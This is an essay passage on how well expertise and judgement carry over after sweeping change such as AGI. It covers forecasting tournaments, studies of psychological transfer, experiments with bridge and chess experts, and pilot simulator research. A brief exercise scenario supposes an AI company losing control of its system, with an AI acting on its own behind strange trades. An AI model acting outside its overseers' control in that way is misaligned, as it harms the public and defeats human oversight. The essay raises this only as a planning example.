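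Even a suitable reference class can mislead. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the rate of such clashes in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, equivalent to a steady forecast of 15%. Untrained individuals working alone scored better, at 1.31, equivalent to a steady 19%. The two groups' forecasts were therefore close, and the trained teams may well have been right to say 15%. Staying close to the historical rate will make people more accurate on most questions and slightly less accurate when something unusual happens.

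The tournament is still the strongest evidence that judgement transfers. The same people stayed ahead on a new set of questions, in a competition that covered subjects as different as Silvio Berlusconi's hold on office, a no-fly zone over Syria and Russian missile tests. Although the subjects varied widely, the task stayed similar. The questions always had definite answers and deadlines. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* adds that the questions generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and that the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. For this reason, *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) warns against assuming that tournament accuracy would hold up in messier real situations. The forecasters were also given their questions, whereas a specialist in digital minds spends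 much of her time working out which questions to ask.

### Twenty-five years ahead

Long-range forecasts are hard to evaluate because they are often too vague for anyone to say later whether they came true. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the large philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, gives this as one reason why even a study the funder had commissioned was difficult to learn from.

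A small set of Tetlock's long-range forecasts avoided this problem. In 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to his main study, he had asked people to estimate the probability of various changes within 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 all those periods had ended. He and his colleagues had picked changes that happen slowly and rarely, to give forecasters a fair chance. One set of questions was about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and confirm it with a nuclear test. The other, used only in 1997, was about which countries would lose territory to secession or have their borders changed. Forecasters counted as experts if the topic was a substantial part of their professional work, and the non-experts were well-educated generalists.

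The experts clearly did better on nuclear weapons. Their average Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-experts, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. Both groups were well calibrated, and the difference was mostly in resolution, meaning that the experts were better at picking out the right countries. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. At 10 and 25 years, the experts also beat two simple rules by wide margins. One predicted no change, and the other used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

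On borders, experts scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Errors on borders grew about 2.5 times as fast over time as errors on nuclear weapons.

In *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism*, a later contribution to a symposium on the study, Tetlock writes that the specialists' surprising success undercuts the common claim that specialists in world politics struggle to beat well-informed generalists. But the evidence is thin. The study included only 4 proliferation experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The statistical test treated every combination of country and period as a separate observation, although one event, such as Pakistan's tests in 1998, determined the outcome of several. This makes the result less certain than its p-value of under 0.001 would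 suggest. Still, the result doesn't seem to depend on one chance outcome. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, the experts' advantage rose slightly.

Tetlock and colleagues didn't test why expertise helped with questions about nuclear proliferation but not with those about borders. One plausible reason is that a country can't build a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, and the programmes that produce them take years and leave traces experts can recognise. Secession depends more on leaders, crowds and luck. If this is right, early specialists should be more useful where outcomes depend on physical bottlenecks. Somebody who studies space resources could work out which countries will be able to reach an asteroid, much as an expert on proliferation works out who can enrich uranium. The questions facing a specialist in power-sharing after AGI look more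 like those about borders.

The same study also gives a reason to be wary of experts' confidence. In 1997 the forecasters estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts gave it 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while non-experts gave it 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better, as anyone with lower estimates would have, whether or not those estimates were reasonable. If there had been an attack before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 on these questions against the non-experts' 0.73 (lower is better).

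Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic rule for catastrophes. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it probability f receives a penalty of −ln(f), which is 2.3 for a forecast of 10% and 4.6 for a forecast of 1%. Under the Brier score, the penalties would be 0.81 and 0.98, which hardly separates the two forecasters. The logarithmic rule heavily penalizes forecasters who dismiss a disaster that then occurs, but it can't help to compare forecasters before the disaster happens.

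The 1988 forecasts also cover a period that includes the Soviet collapse of 1991, the kind of break in conditions that the survival share is about. We can't use them to measure how much of the experts' knowledge survived the collapse, because the researchers scored only the earlier forecasts and didn't test the experts again afterwards. An expert who failed to foresee the collapse might still have been the best person to explain, in 1992, what to do about the weapons left in Ukraine.

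### A tournament on existential risk

The closest test of judgement about the future of AI began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to answer forecasting questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the merged groups debated and forecast again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and also rewarded persuasive arguments.

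By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists working in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and specialists had spent months hearing each other's reasons, so their final forecasts weren't independent, and their similar accuracy is weaker evidence of how well either would have done without the other.

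Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its third percentile. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. The proliferation experts had beaten similar rules only on longer-range forecasts, where there was more time for something to change. A rule that predicts no change would presumably do very badly during an intelligence explosion, but people might not do well either.

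Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to give weak evidence of beating the no-change rule but not the trend. This gain comes from combining the group's forecasts, so no member can reproduce it alone on the next problem. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* at first blurred the difference between individual skill and pooling by crediting superforecasters in one section, then changed the wording to credit the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts.

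### Surprised by AI

Parity overall hides a large difference on AI. Three questions asked how well language models would score on standard tests by a given date. A fourth asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each side gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
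|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, a test across many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were surprised, but the specialists were less so. If these had been yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who gave 24.6% would have a Brier score of 0.57 and one who gave 9.7% would have 0.82, where lower is better. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25. Subject knowledge helped, but the specialists still gave three of the four outcomes a chance of 25% or less. Their knowledge was also of a field in which systems and test results already existed.

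Knowledge may not be what helped the specialists on the AI questions. They may simply expect more of their own field than outsiders do, and the climate questions fit this explanation. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, specialists expected $3.50, and the true price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, specialists expected 0.60 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists predicted faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Half a dozen questions are too few to show whether the specialists were insightful or just enthusiastic, but they are a reason not to conclude from the AI results that specialists forecast better in general.

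The superforecasters' failure also says something about general judgement. The habit of expecting change to be slow serves people well on most questions about governments and wars, and it probably contributed to their low estimates for AI. If so, their judgement did carry over to the new subject, but so did assumptions that suited the old ones. (The institute claimed in July 2026 that AI models had themselves reached parity with superforecasters, a claim that Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, questions and that Good Judgment, in *Not So Fast*, also resists, though as a firm with clients for its superforecasters it has a commercial interest.)

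### From short questions to long-run risk

Nobody can yet score forecasts about the end of the century, so the institute checked whether people who did well on the short-term questions shared a view of the long-term ones. It found no shared view, with correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 all close to zero and none statistically significant.

Skill at near-term forecasting may not transfer to judgements about existential risk, but the data can't establish this. Testing it would require knowing who is right about 2100, and the correlations show only that accurate near-term forecasters don't cluster around one answer. The correlations might also be near zero because 38 questions are too few to tell good forecasters from lucky ones, particularly when participants were so evenly matched. For now, neither side's forecasting record can settle the argument.

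In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. If no such catastrophe happens by then, the Brier scores of these two estimates will differ by only 0.04, even though one is more than 160 times the other. Participants therefore looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

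More of the original tournament's questions will also have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The institute has also planned a panel of experts to follow their predictions about AI over time. Repeated forecasts could show how quickly specialists and generalists change their minds after a surprise, which a single round can't. On a problem that nobody foresaw accurately, that speed may matter more than whose first guess was closer.

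## What happens to specialised knowledge when conditions change?

How quickly a specialist recovers from a surprise depends partly on how much of what she already knew still applies. Psychologists call this the problem of transfer and have studied it for more than a century. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that learning carries over from one task to another to the extent that the two share elements. On that view, analytic geometry should help people learn calculus because the subjects overlap, while Latin grammar shouldn't help at all.

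But two tasks can overlap in some respects and differ in others. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), think researchers have made little progress on whether far transfer happens because they kept comparing different things under the same name. They sort studies along nine dimensions. Three describe the content that people carry over:

- The learned skill can be anything from a fixed procedure to a general principle.
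- The change in performance can be in speed, in accuracy or in the approach people choose.
- Memory demands vary too. Sometimes people only have to carry out what they learned, and sometimes they first have to remember it and realise that it applies.

The other six describe the context: the field of knowledge, the physical surroundings, the time that has passed, the purpose of the activity (such as study or work), whether people act alone or with others, and the medium, such as speech or writing.

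Suppose a specialist in space resources advises a government on asteroid mining 20 years from now. Her field is the same, but the time and social setting are very different. If somebody asks her next week about mining the deep seabed, little time has passed, but the question is further from her field. It is not obvious which case is the farther transfer, and Barnett and Ceci consider it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer.

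The survival share measures whether her knowledge is still true, but not whether she will remember it at the right moment and see that it applies. Experiments suggest that people often fail to do so.

### Knowledge that nobody thinks to use

A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays will harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students this puzzle, known as the radiation problem. Some had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will blow up any large force but let small groups pass, so he splits his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive together.

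Other students read about a general who had the same roads and the same idea of dividing his troops, but was organising a parade to impress a dictator. The solution was worded almost identically, but the problem was less like the doctor's. The table combines results from two of the experiments and counts partial solutions.

| What students read first | Did a hint mention the story? | Share who found the solution |
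|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 8% of 50 |
| Fortress story | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| Parade story | Yes | 49% of 45 |
| Fortress story, memorised with two others | Yes | 92% of 12 |
| Fortress story, memorised with two others | No | 20% of 15 |

Both groups in the last two rows had memorised the story a short time earlier, and they remembered it about equally well, recalling 32 to 34 of its 43 points on average. The hint said only that one of the stories might help. Of the 15 students who didn't get the hint, three found at least part of the solution, but two of those said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one noticed the connection and used it successfully.

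These groups were tiny, and the percentages vary between experiments. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, with no other stories to memorise, about 40% made the connection unprompted. According to Pedone (2001), about 10% of people in the early studies solved the problem with no story, about 30% solved it with one, and roughly another 50% solved it after a hint. When Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, people who read the story but received no hint did no better than people who hadn't read it. Teachers see the same problem, and the review *Transfer* describes biology students who have learned a concept but don't realise that it applies in a new context.

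Many specialists will be told when their knowledge is relevant. If a government has a problem that everyone calls "digital minds", officials will consult the people who study digital minds. But the problem may arrive under another name. The first serious case could be a dispute over whether a cloud provider owes compensation for deleting a customer's AI system. Lawyers would probably treat it as a contract issue, and an expert on what counts as death for a mind with saved copies might never hear of it, or might read about it without seeing the connection.

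Studying more than one example makes people better at noticing when a known solution fits a new problem. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tested whether people would transfer more if they formed a general schema, such as "when one large force would do damage, use many small ones that converge". Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that reading two analogous stories instead of one raised both the share of people who solved the problem before a hint to use the stories and the total share who had solved it after the hint. This is a reason for a specialist in space law to compare the treaties on Antarctica and the deep seabed instead of learning one of them twice as thoroughly, because whatever the two have in common is then more likely to come to mind in a third case.

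Specialists may also notice relevant facts because they have been puzzling over unsolved problems for years. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people insight problems, let them get stuck, and then had them come across useful analogies during other tasks. Without being told to, people used these analogies to solve problems they had failed earlier. But Gick and Holyoak had previously let one group work on the radiation problem for ten minutes before reading the fortress story, and that group was no more likely to make the connection. It's therefore unclear how much specialists gain just from having the question in mind, though years of thinking about it may well help more than ten minutes.

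A person who retrieves the right case still has work to do. Besides retrieval, Novick and Holyoak (1991) list mapping, which means matching the parts of the old problem to those of the new one, and they consider a further process, adapting the old solution so that it fits. For example, the general could divide his army by giving orders, but the doctor may need several machines.

### Training the mind in general

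If hard thinking about any subject strengthened thinking in general, it would hardly matter whether a specialist's knowledge stayed useful, because the specialist would still be better at thinking. Researchers have tested versions of this idea with chess lessons, music lessons and computer exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of ten earlier meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and almost 22,000 participants. It measured effects as g, the trained group's extra improvement divided by the standard deviation of scores. The middle column of the table covers every included study. The last column covers only studies with an active control group, whose members did some other demanding activity and so had similar reasons to expect to improve.

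| Training and outcome | All studies | Active control groups |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory: other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Working memory: reasoning, language and other skills | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Music: general thinking and school skills | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Chess: general thinking and school skills | 0.13 | 0.05 |

When Sala and colleagues also corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results more readily than negative ones, the two working-memory figures in the last column fell to 0.19 and 0.01. At 0.19, the average trained person would do better than about 58% of untrained people on other memory tasks, while 0.01 means that training makes essentially no difference.

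Transfer also seems to decline gradually as tasks become less like the training. In *Working memory training in typically developing children*, Sala and Gobet pooled 41 studies and found that the gain on memory tasks was proportional to how closely the task resembled the training, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected.

The evidence on chess is weaker than the table suggests. Only three chess studies had an active control group, and the uncertainty around their average runs from −0.15 to 0.25, so they can't rule out a modest benefit. The result for music is disputed. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* reanalysed the data behind a later analysis by Sala and Gobet and found a significant effect. It argues that Sala and Gobet left out near-transfer results for the music groups but kept them for the active control groups. Sala and colleagues also measured only what people could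 do immediately after training, so they would have missed a benefit that took time to appear.

These studies don't show that ten years of research on power-sharing can't improve a researcher's judgement, since that work is very different from a child's chess lessons. But they do remove one easy argument that it must have. If she is good at several unrelated subjects, that may be because she learns faster than others and would have done so anyway, which is how Sala and colleagues explain people who excel in more than one field. The success of forecasters across many subjects doesn't contradict this, since their task stayed much the same. The weaker the case for far transfer, the more the value of her ten years depends on how much of her subject knowledge remains useful.

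### New rules for bridge players

In bridge, four players each put down a card, and whoever wins the round leads the next one. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg (1989) had experts and novices play against a computer under altered rules. Some changes affected only the surface of the game, such as new names for the suits and high cards. A deeper change made the player who had put down the lowest card lead the next round.

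Players coped with the surface changes fairly easily. The deep change, which altered the rule about leading, hurt the experts more than the novices, at least at first. Experts plan several rounds ahead, and much of the planning is about when to take the lead and when to give it up. Those plans stopped working under the new rule, and novices were less affected because they had fewer of them.

A player whose score drops more can still be the better player. For example, someone who falls from 90 to 60 still outscores someone who falls from 40 to 35. So the experiment shows that deep changes destroy part of an expert's advantage, but it doesn't show that a country would be better off asking beginners.

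Experts may rely on the deep structure of a problem because that is what they pay attention to. *Expertise as mental set* reviews studies in which novices or people of intermediate skill remembered the surface details of what they had read better than experts did, for example in medical diagnosis. An expert who mostly stores a problem's structure will have little trouble if the details change, but will struggle if the structure does.

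The bridge experiment also shows that the size of a change is a poor predictor of how much knowledge it makes useless. Renaming the suits alters every card in the pack, while the deep change altered one sentence in the rules. A century of technological progress in a decade would make the world look very different, but most of a specialist's knowledge might still apply. A single development that attracted little attention when it happened might also make that knowledge useless.

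The management scholar Dane, in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010), uses the term cognitive entrenchment for a high degree of stability in people's organised knowledge of a field. He proposes that experts can avoid entrenchment, because it depends on their surroundings and where they direct their attention as well as on how expert they are. This challenges a common view that people become less flexible as they gain expertise, and so worse at adapting and finding new ideas. If he is right, a specialist whose work keeps changing should be at less risk of entrenchment than one who has spent ten years refining a single scenario. But this is a theory about how existing findings fit together, and it needs its own tests.

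Having one good idea can stop people from looking for others, and this may not take ten years. In Gick and Holyoak's second experiment, students who had read a short story about a fortress proposed an average of 1.17 solutions to the radiation problem besides the one in the story, compared with 2.12 for students who had read nothing. Among those who had read nothing, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2% of those who had read the story.

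People can also carry over a bad idea. When students had to solve the general's problem themselves, some proposed sending small groups down one road, one after another. Of these students, 42% went on to suggest spreading the rays over time, against 14% of the rest. That doesn't work, because the tumour and the healthy tissue in the way would still receive the same radiation. The students may not have believed in every idea they wrote down, but the example shows how a sensible plan for one problem can lead to a useless plan for a similar one.

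### Do the best experts get stuck less?

In chess, knowing a familiar solution seems to make it harder to find a better one. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet, in *Inflexibility of experts* (2008), gave players positions that had both a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. Even experts often saw the familiar solution and then failed to find the better one, and their performance fell to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. But this happened less to stronger players, which suggests that people become more flexible as they go from good to excellent.

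The two results can be reconciled because the studies tested different abilities. Bilalić and his colleagues tested whether experts could look past their first idea in a familiar game, since the rules of chess stayed the same and the better solution used moves that every player knew. Frensch and Sternberg tested whether experts could cope when the game changed. A grandmaster might be very good at the first and no better than anyone else at the second. Even moving to a different part of their own field seems to hurt experts' performance, since Sala and colleagues cite studies in which it dropped significantly.

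The chess result is also less reassuring for specialists in post-AGI problems than for chess players. The strongest players learned from thousands of games with quick feedback, which these specialists don't get. The specialists may therefore know enough to have a favourite answer, as good players do, but lack the experience that helps the best players look beyond it. That could leave them worse off than either a beginner with no favourite answer or a master. This is speculation, since nobody has run such an experiment on them.

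Experts may also have trouble noticing when they are stuck. *Expertise as mental set* describes research in which experts on physics and music understood texts about their subjects better than non-experts did, but overestimated their own understanding, while non-experts estimated theirs more accurately. A specialist who reads the first reports on a new kind of AI system could wrongly think she understands it because many of the terms are familiar.

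### Learning the new situation faster

In 1986 the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished two kinds of expert. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can change methods and learn quickly when a familiar routine stops working. For example, a cook who knows what eggs do in a cake can look for another ingredient that does the same job if the shop has none, while a cook who only follows recipes will struggle.

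Hatano and Inagaki thought that people were more likely to become adaptive experts if their tasks varied, if mistakes did little enough harm to allow experiments, and if those around them valued understanding more than fast results. The scientists who directed two Mars rovers from 2004 are a good example of adaptive expertise. They became much more efficient while still adapting to unexpected events and dwindling resources. But they regularly faced new problems and could see how their last solution had worked. A specialist in post-AGI problems can experiment with little risk, since nobody acts on most of her conclusions, but she encounters little variety to learn from.

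Adaptive expertise is easy to miss in an ordinary test of transfer, as John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued in 1999. Most experiments, they said, give people a new problem to solve without help and count how many succeed. Outside the laboratory, people can look things up, ask someone or try again. Bransford and Schwartz wanted researchers to test preparation for future learning, meaning how well earlier study helps people learn what they need once they have the chance.

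Researchers asked schoolchildren and college students to plan how to save the bald eagle from extinction. Both groups produced poor plans, so the extra years of education seemed to have made no difference. The researchers then asked what they would want to know to make a better plan. The children mostly asked about individual eagles, such as what they ate. The college students asked about the ecosystems that eagles depended on, and the answers to those questions would have been much more useful.

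*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* also calls the classic definition of transfer too narrow. It discusses research by the anthropologist Jean Lave (1988), who found that educated adults comparing prices in shops didn't use the arithmetic they had learned at school, and concluded that learning doesn't transfer from school to everyday life. That conclusion is fair if transfer means repeating the exact procedure learned, but under that definition every new method counts as a failure, even a better one.

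Gick and Holyoak's last experiment tested whether people notice analogies, but its results also show how a test without help can mislead. Of the 37 people who read the fortress story, 21 failed to solve the radiation problem before they received a hint to use the story. Nine of the ten people who read an irrelevant story also failed. Nobody could have told from their answers at that point which of the 30 had useful knowledge. After the hint, 12 of the 21 solved the problem and none of the nine did.

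Schwartz and Martin (2004) tested whether earlier study helps people learn something new, as well as reuse what they already know. In statistics lessons for 14- and 15-year-olds, some students were shown a method for comparing scores from different sets of data and practised it. Others had to invent their own method, and generally failed to find the standard one. In a later test, half of each group was given a worked example containing a technique they would need for a harder question. The students who had tried to invent a method did better on that question than the other group if they had seen the example, but no better if they hadn't.

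That is probably the best experimental support for starting early on post-AGI problems. Like the students who tried to invent a method, specialists in digital minds are working on a problem before anyone can show them the answer, and most of their answers will probably be wrong. But when real digital minds arrive, the work may help them see which facts about those minds matter. If so, it would be fairer to judge these specialists by how much sooner they could give good advice than an able newcomer who started when the problem became concrete, rather than by how many of their present conclusions hold up.

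But a classroom is very different from an intelligence explosion. The students used their preparation within days or weeks, and the worked example was correct and written to be understood. In the early months after AGI, people may have to learn from contradictory reports, some of them written by interested parties. Preparation can also mislead people. Someone who has spent years expecting the first digital minds to be copies of human brains may study the wrong features of the ones that appear, and learn more slowly than a newcomer.

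### Which changes would undo the knowledge?

The bridge experiment suggests looking for the few assumptions that a specialist's other conclusions depend on. Suppose she knows 100 things about her subject, and each has an 80% chance of still being true when the problem arrives. If these chances are independent, she can be almost certain that between 70 and 90 of the 100 will still be true. If all 100 depend on a single assumption that has an 80% chance of holding, the expected number is still 80, but there is a 20% chance that none will be.

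Replacing human crews with robots would mostly be a superficial change for a specialist in space resources. Mining would be cheaper and the industry would look very different, but the orbits, the location of the useful materials and the reasons for states to quarrel over them would be the same. It would be a much deeper change if machines in space could build more machines from local materials. Much of what she knows about costs, and about which countries can reach an asteroid, depends on the limits that launching from Earth now places on what anyone can do in space. Once a small first shipment could grow into an industry by itself, launch costs would do little to predict who would end up with most of the resources. She would still know how orbits work, but her views on who needs to sign a treaty could be badly wrong.

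A specialist in the legal status of digital minds could cope with a new type of hardware, or with a law that used another term for them. She could probably also cope with copying, because people in her field already think about it. But suppose the systems constantly shared memories and split and merged many times an hour, so that there was no answer to how many there were. Rules on property, contracts, votes and punishment can only be applied to an identifiable party. She could know what to do with 1,000 copies of one mind and still have no idea what to do with a system that isn't any particular number of minds. Her knowledge of how courts have treated companies might stay more useful than her work on individual rights, since companies can also merge and divide.

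Knowledge about power-sharing would mostly survive if the rivals turned out to be two companies, or two countries that nobody is worried about today. It applies as long as each side is unsure of winning and prefers a certain share to a gamble. A change in how agreements are kept would do much more damage. Diplomats know how to make promises credible through methods such as inspections, gradual steps and the threat of retaliation, and most of this knowledge is useful because nobody can force a powerful state to keep its word. If both sides could hand over control to AI systems that would reliably carry out an agreement whatever their owners later wanted, much of this knowledge would be obsolete, even though the problem would be easier.

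None of these specialists can know which of the changes will happen, but they could deliberately rework their subject with one rule altered, as the bridge players had to. The specialist in digital minds, for example, could assume for a month that minds can't be counted and see which of her conclusions she would have to give up. She wouldn't learn whether the assumption was true, but she would get some practice at reasoning about digital minds without counting them.

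## Do crisis experience and professional contacts carry over?

A specialist whose subject knowledge is out of date may still have crisis experience and professional contacts. It is hard to test whether these help with a new problem, because researchers can't repeat a diplomatic crisis with one thing changed. In-flight emergencies are easier to study, because airline pilots rehearse them regularly and researchers can give many pilots the same emergency in a flight simulator.

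### Emergencies in the simulator

Steve Casner, a NASA research psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the study, all 18 responded correctly when an emergency happened just as it does in training. The researchers then presented the same emergencies in circumstances that differed from the usual drill, and the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Geven thinks ordinary drills don't train pilots to recognise an emergency. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail can practise the response, but doesn't have to work out what has gone wrong.

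Landman, Groen and colleagues note in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017) that Casner's team didn't report checking whether the pilots were surprised. Landman's team ran a more tightly controlled experiment with 20 airline pilots, who first practised recovering from stalls. In a stall, a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot's priority is to push the nose down.

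Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. One time, the researchers told him when to expect it. The other time, they let him believe that the experiment had moved on to illusions of motion, and just as the stall began, they asked him to look away from the instruments and rate how sick he felt. Some pilots had the surprise stall first and others had it second. The table shows how many of the 20 pilots carried out each part of the recovery as instructed.

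| Part of the recovery | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 | 6 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Pushed down promptly and for long enough | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim control to help | 9 | 3 |

Fourteen pilots followed fewer of the instructions when surprised, and none followed more. They also took 4.1 seconds to react instead of 2.0, although looking away from the instruments probably explains some of the delay. The pilots' anxiety ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so fear was probably not the main problem. One pilot said he'd had a different "mental image" of what was coming and had to switch.

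All the pilots still recovered without a dramatic loss of height. Many also missed steps when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that better-trained pilots might have coped with the surprise.

### Practising with variety

Another simulator experiment tested a remedy on 20 airline pilots, in two groups of ten. Both groups flew 14 short practice runs in an unfamiliar type of aircraft that included engine and rudder failures. One group knew in advance what would fail and repeated each exercise several times before moving on. The researchers told the other group only that something would go wrong, explained the fault after the first run in each pair, and varied the order, timing and wind.

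In the main test, one engine gradually lost power and then the rudder became much less effective. Both groups had practised with each fault, but not with the two together, and nobody had practised landing in that condition. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the other eight in that group lost control in the air.

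The pilots with varied practice had taken longer to identify faults during practice. An instructor who judged the two courses by performance during practice could easily have preferred the worse one.

In another test, which neither group had practised for, the airspeed indicator gradually became wrong. Pilots with varied practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem and the others took 136, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Only nine pilots in each group provided usable times, so a modest benefit is possible. Varied practice clearly helped only where the principles the pilots had practised still applied. This fits the poor record of far transfer and counts against the idea that varied practice makes people good at handling surprises in general.

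Some other evidence is more encouraging. The Flight Safety Foundation reports a study by Gillen in which crews trained to cope with being startled did equally well in a high-altitude and a low-altitude emergency. Gillen took this as a sign that the training worked broadly, but crews could do equally well in both for many other reasons. In a small study described in the Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected*, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed. Test pilots have more experience of aircraft behaving oddly, but they may also have been quicker to begin with. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* that no formal meta-analysis of this field was possible, so the question can't be answered by averaging the results.

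### Exercises for a crisis after AGI

A government that wanted to rehearse for AGI would probably run a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an invented crisis. If the officials are told beforehand that an AI company has lost control of its system, they will practise responding to that problem but not recognising it. In a real crisis, they might first hear about strange financial trades and a power failure at a data centre. Those could come from an AI system acting on its own, a foreign attack or an ordinary fault, and each would need a different response.

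The experiments with pilots suggest running several exercises that start with similar signs but have different causes, without telling officials the subject beforehand. Officials would probably look less competent in these exercises, which might embarrass the funders. But officials may not enjoy the exercises any less, since the pilots rated varied practice as highly as predictable practice.

However, varying the scenarios can't correct a wrong assumption that they all share, such as that governments can switch off any AI system they find. The pilots also took their test almost immediately after practising, so the experiment can't show how much they would have remembered ten years later.

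### What one crisis teaches

Real crises don't depend on a designer's guesses, but few people live through more than one or two. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, ask how organisations learn from such rare events. An organisation wants its members to agree on what happened and to be right about it. They can easily agree without being right, for example by settling on the story that the most senior people prefer.

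People can draw opposite lessons from the same accurate account. After two aircraft narrowly miss each other, a case like those March and colleagues discuss, one person may conclude that the system is dangerous because the planes nearly collided, and another that it is safe because they didn't. The facts of a single incident rarely show who is right.

Luck also makes it harder for leaders to learn from crises which policies are safer. Suppose a cautious policy ends a certain kind of crisis peacefully 95% of the time and a bold one 80% of the time. Four out of five leaders who try the bold policy will see it work, and many will remember it as proof of their nerve. Telling the two policies apart by their results would take dozens of crises, more than any leader faces.

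March and colleagues describe two ways to learn more from limited experience. People can examine an event in greater detail, treating the many small decisions and expectations within it as separate experiences. They can also work through events that nearly happened or might have happened. A veteran of the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, could ask how it would have ended if one local commander had disobeyed his orders, but her answer would depend on what she already believes about how commanders behave. March and colleagues warn that neither method guarantees valid knowledge, or even that the organisation will survive.

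### Do veterans do better in a different crisis?

Many of the same American banks went through both the 1998 Russian debt crisis and the financial crisis that began in 2007. *This Time Is the Same*, a 2012 paper by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz, compares how they did in each. The banks that suffered most in 1998 did worse again in the later crisis, when they should have done relatively well if the first had taught them to be careful. Having the same chief executive in both crises didn't explain the pattern. Banks that borrowed more, relied more on short-term funding and grew faster were more likely to do badly in both.

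All of these banks had been through the 1998 crisis, so the comparison can't show what they would have done without that experience. It does show that a bad experience wasn't enough to make up for whatever had made a bank vulnerable. The two crises were also broadly similar, which should have made the lessons easier to apply. The same is true of SARS and COVID-19, and people often credit some countries' response to COVID-19 to their experience of SARS.

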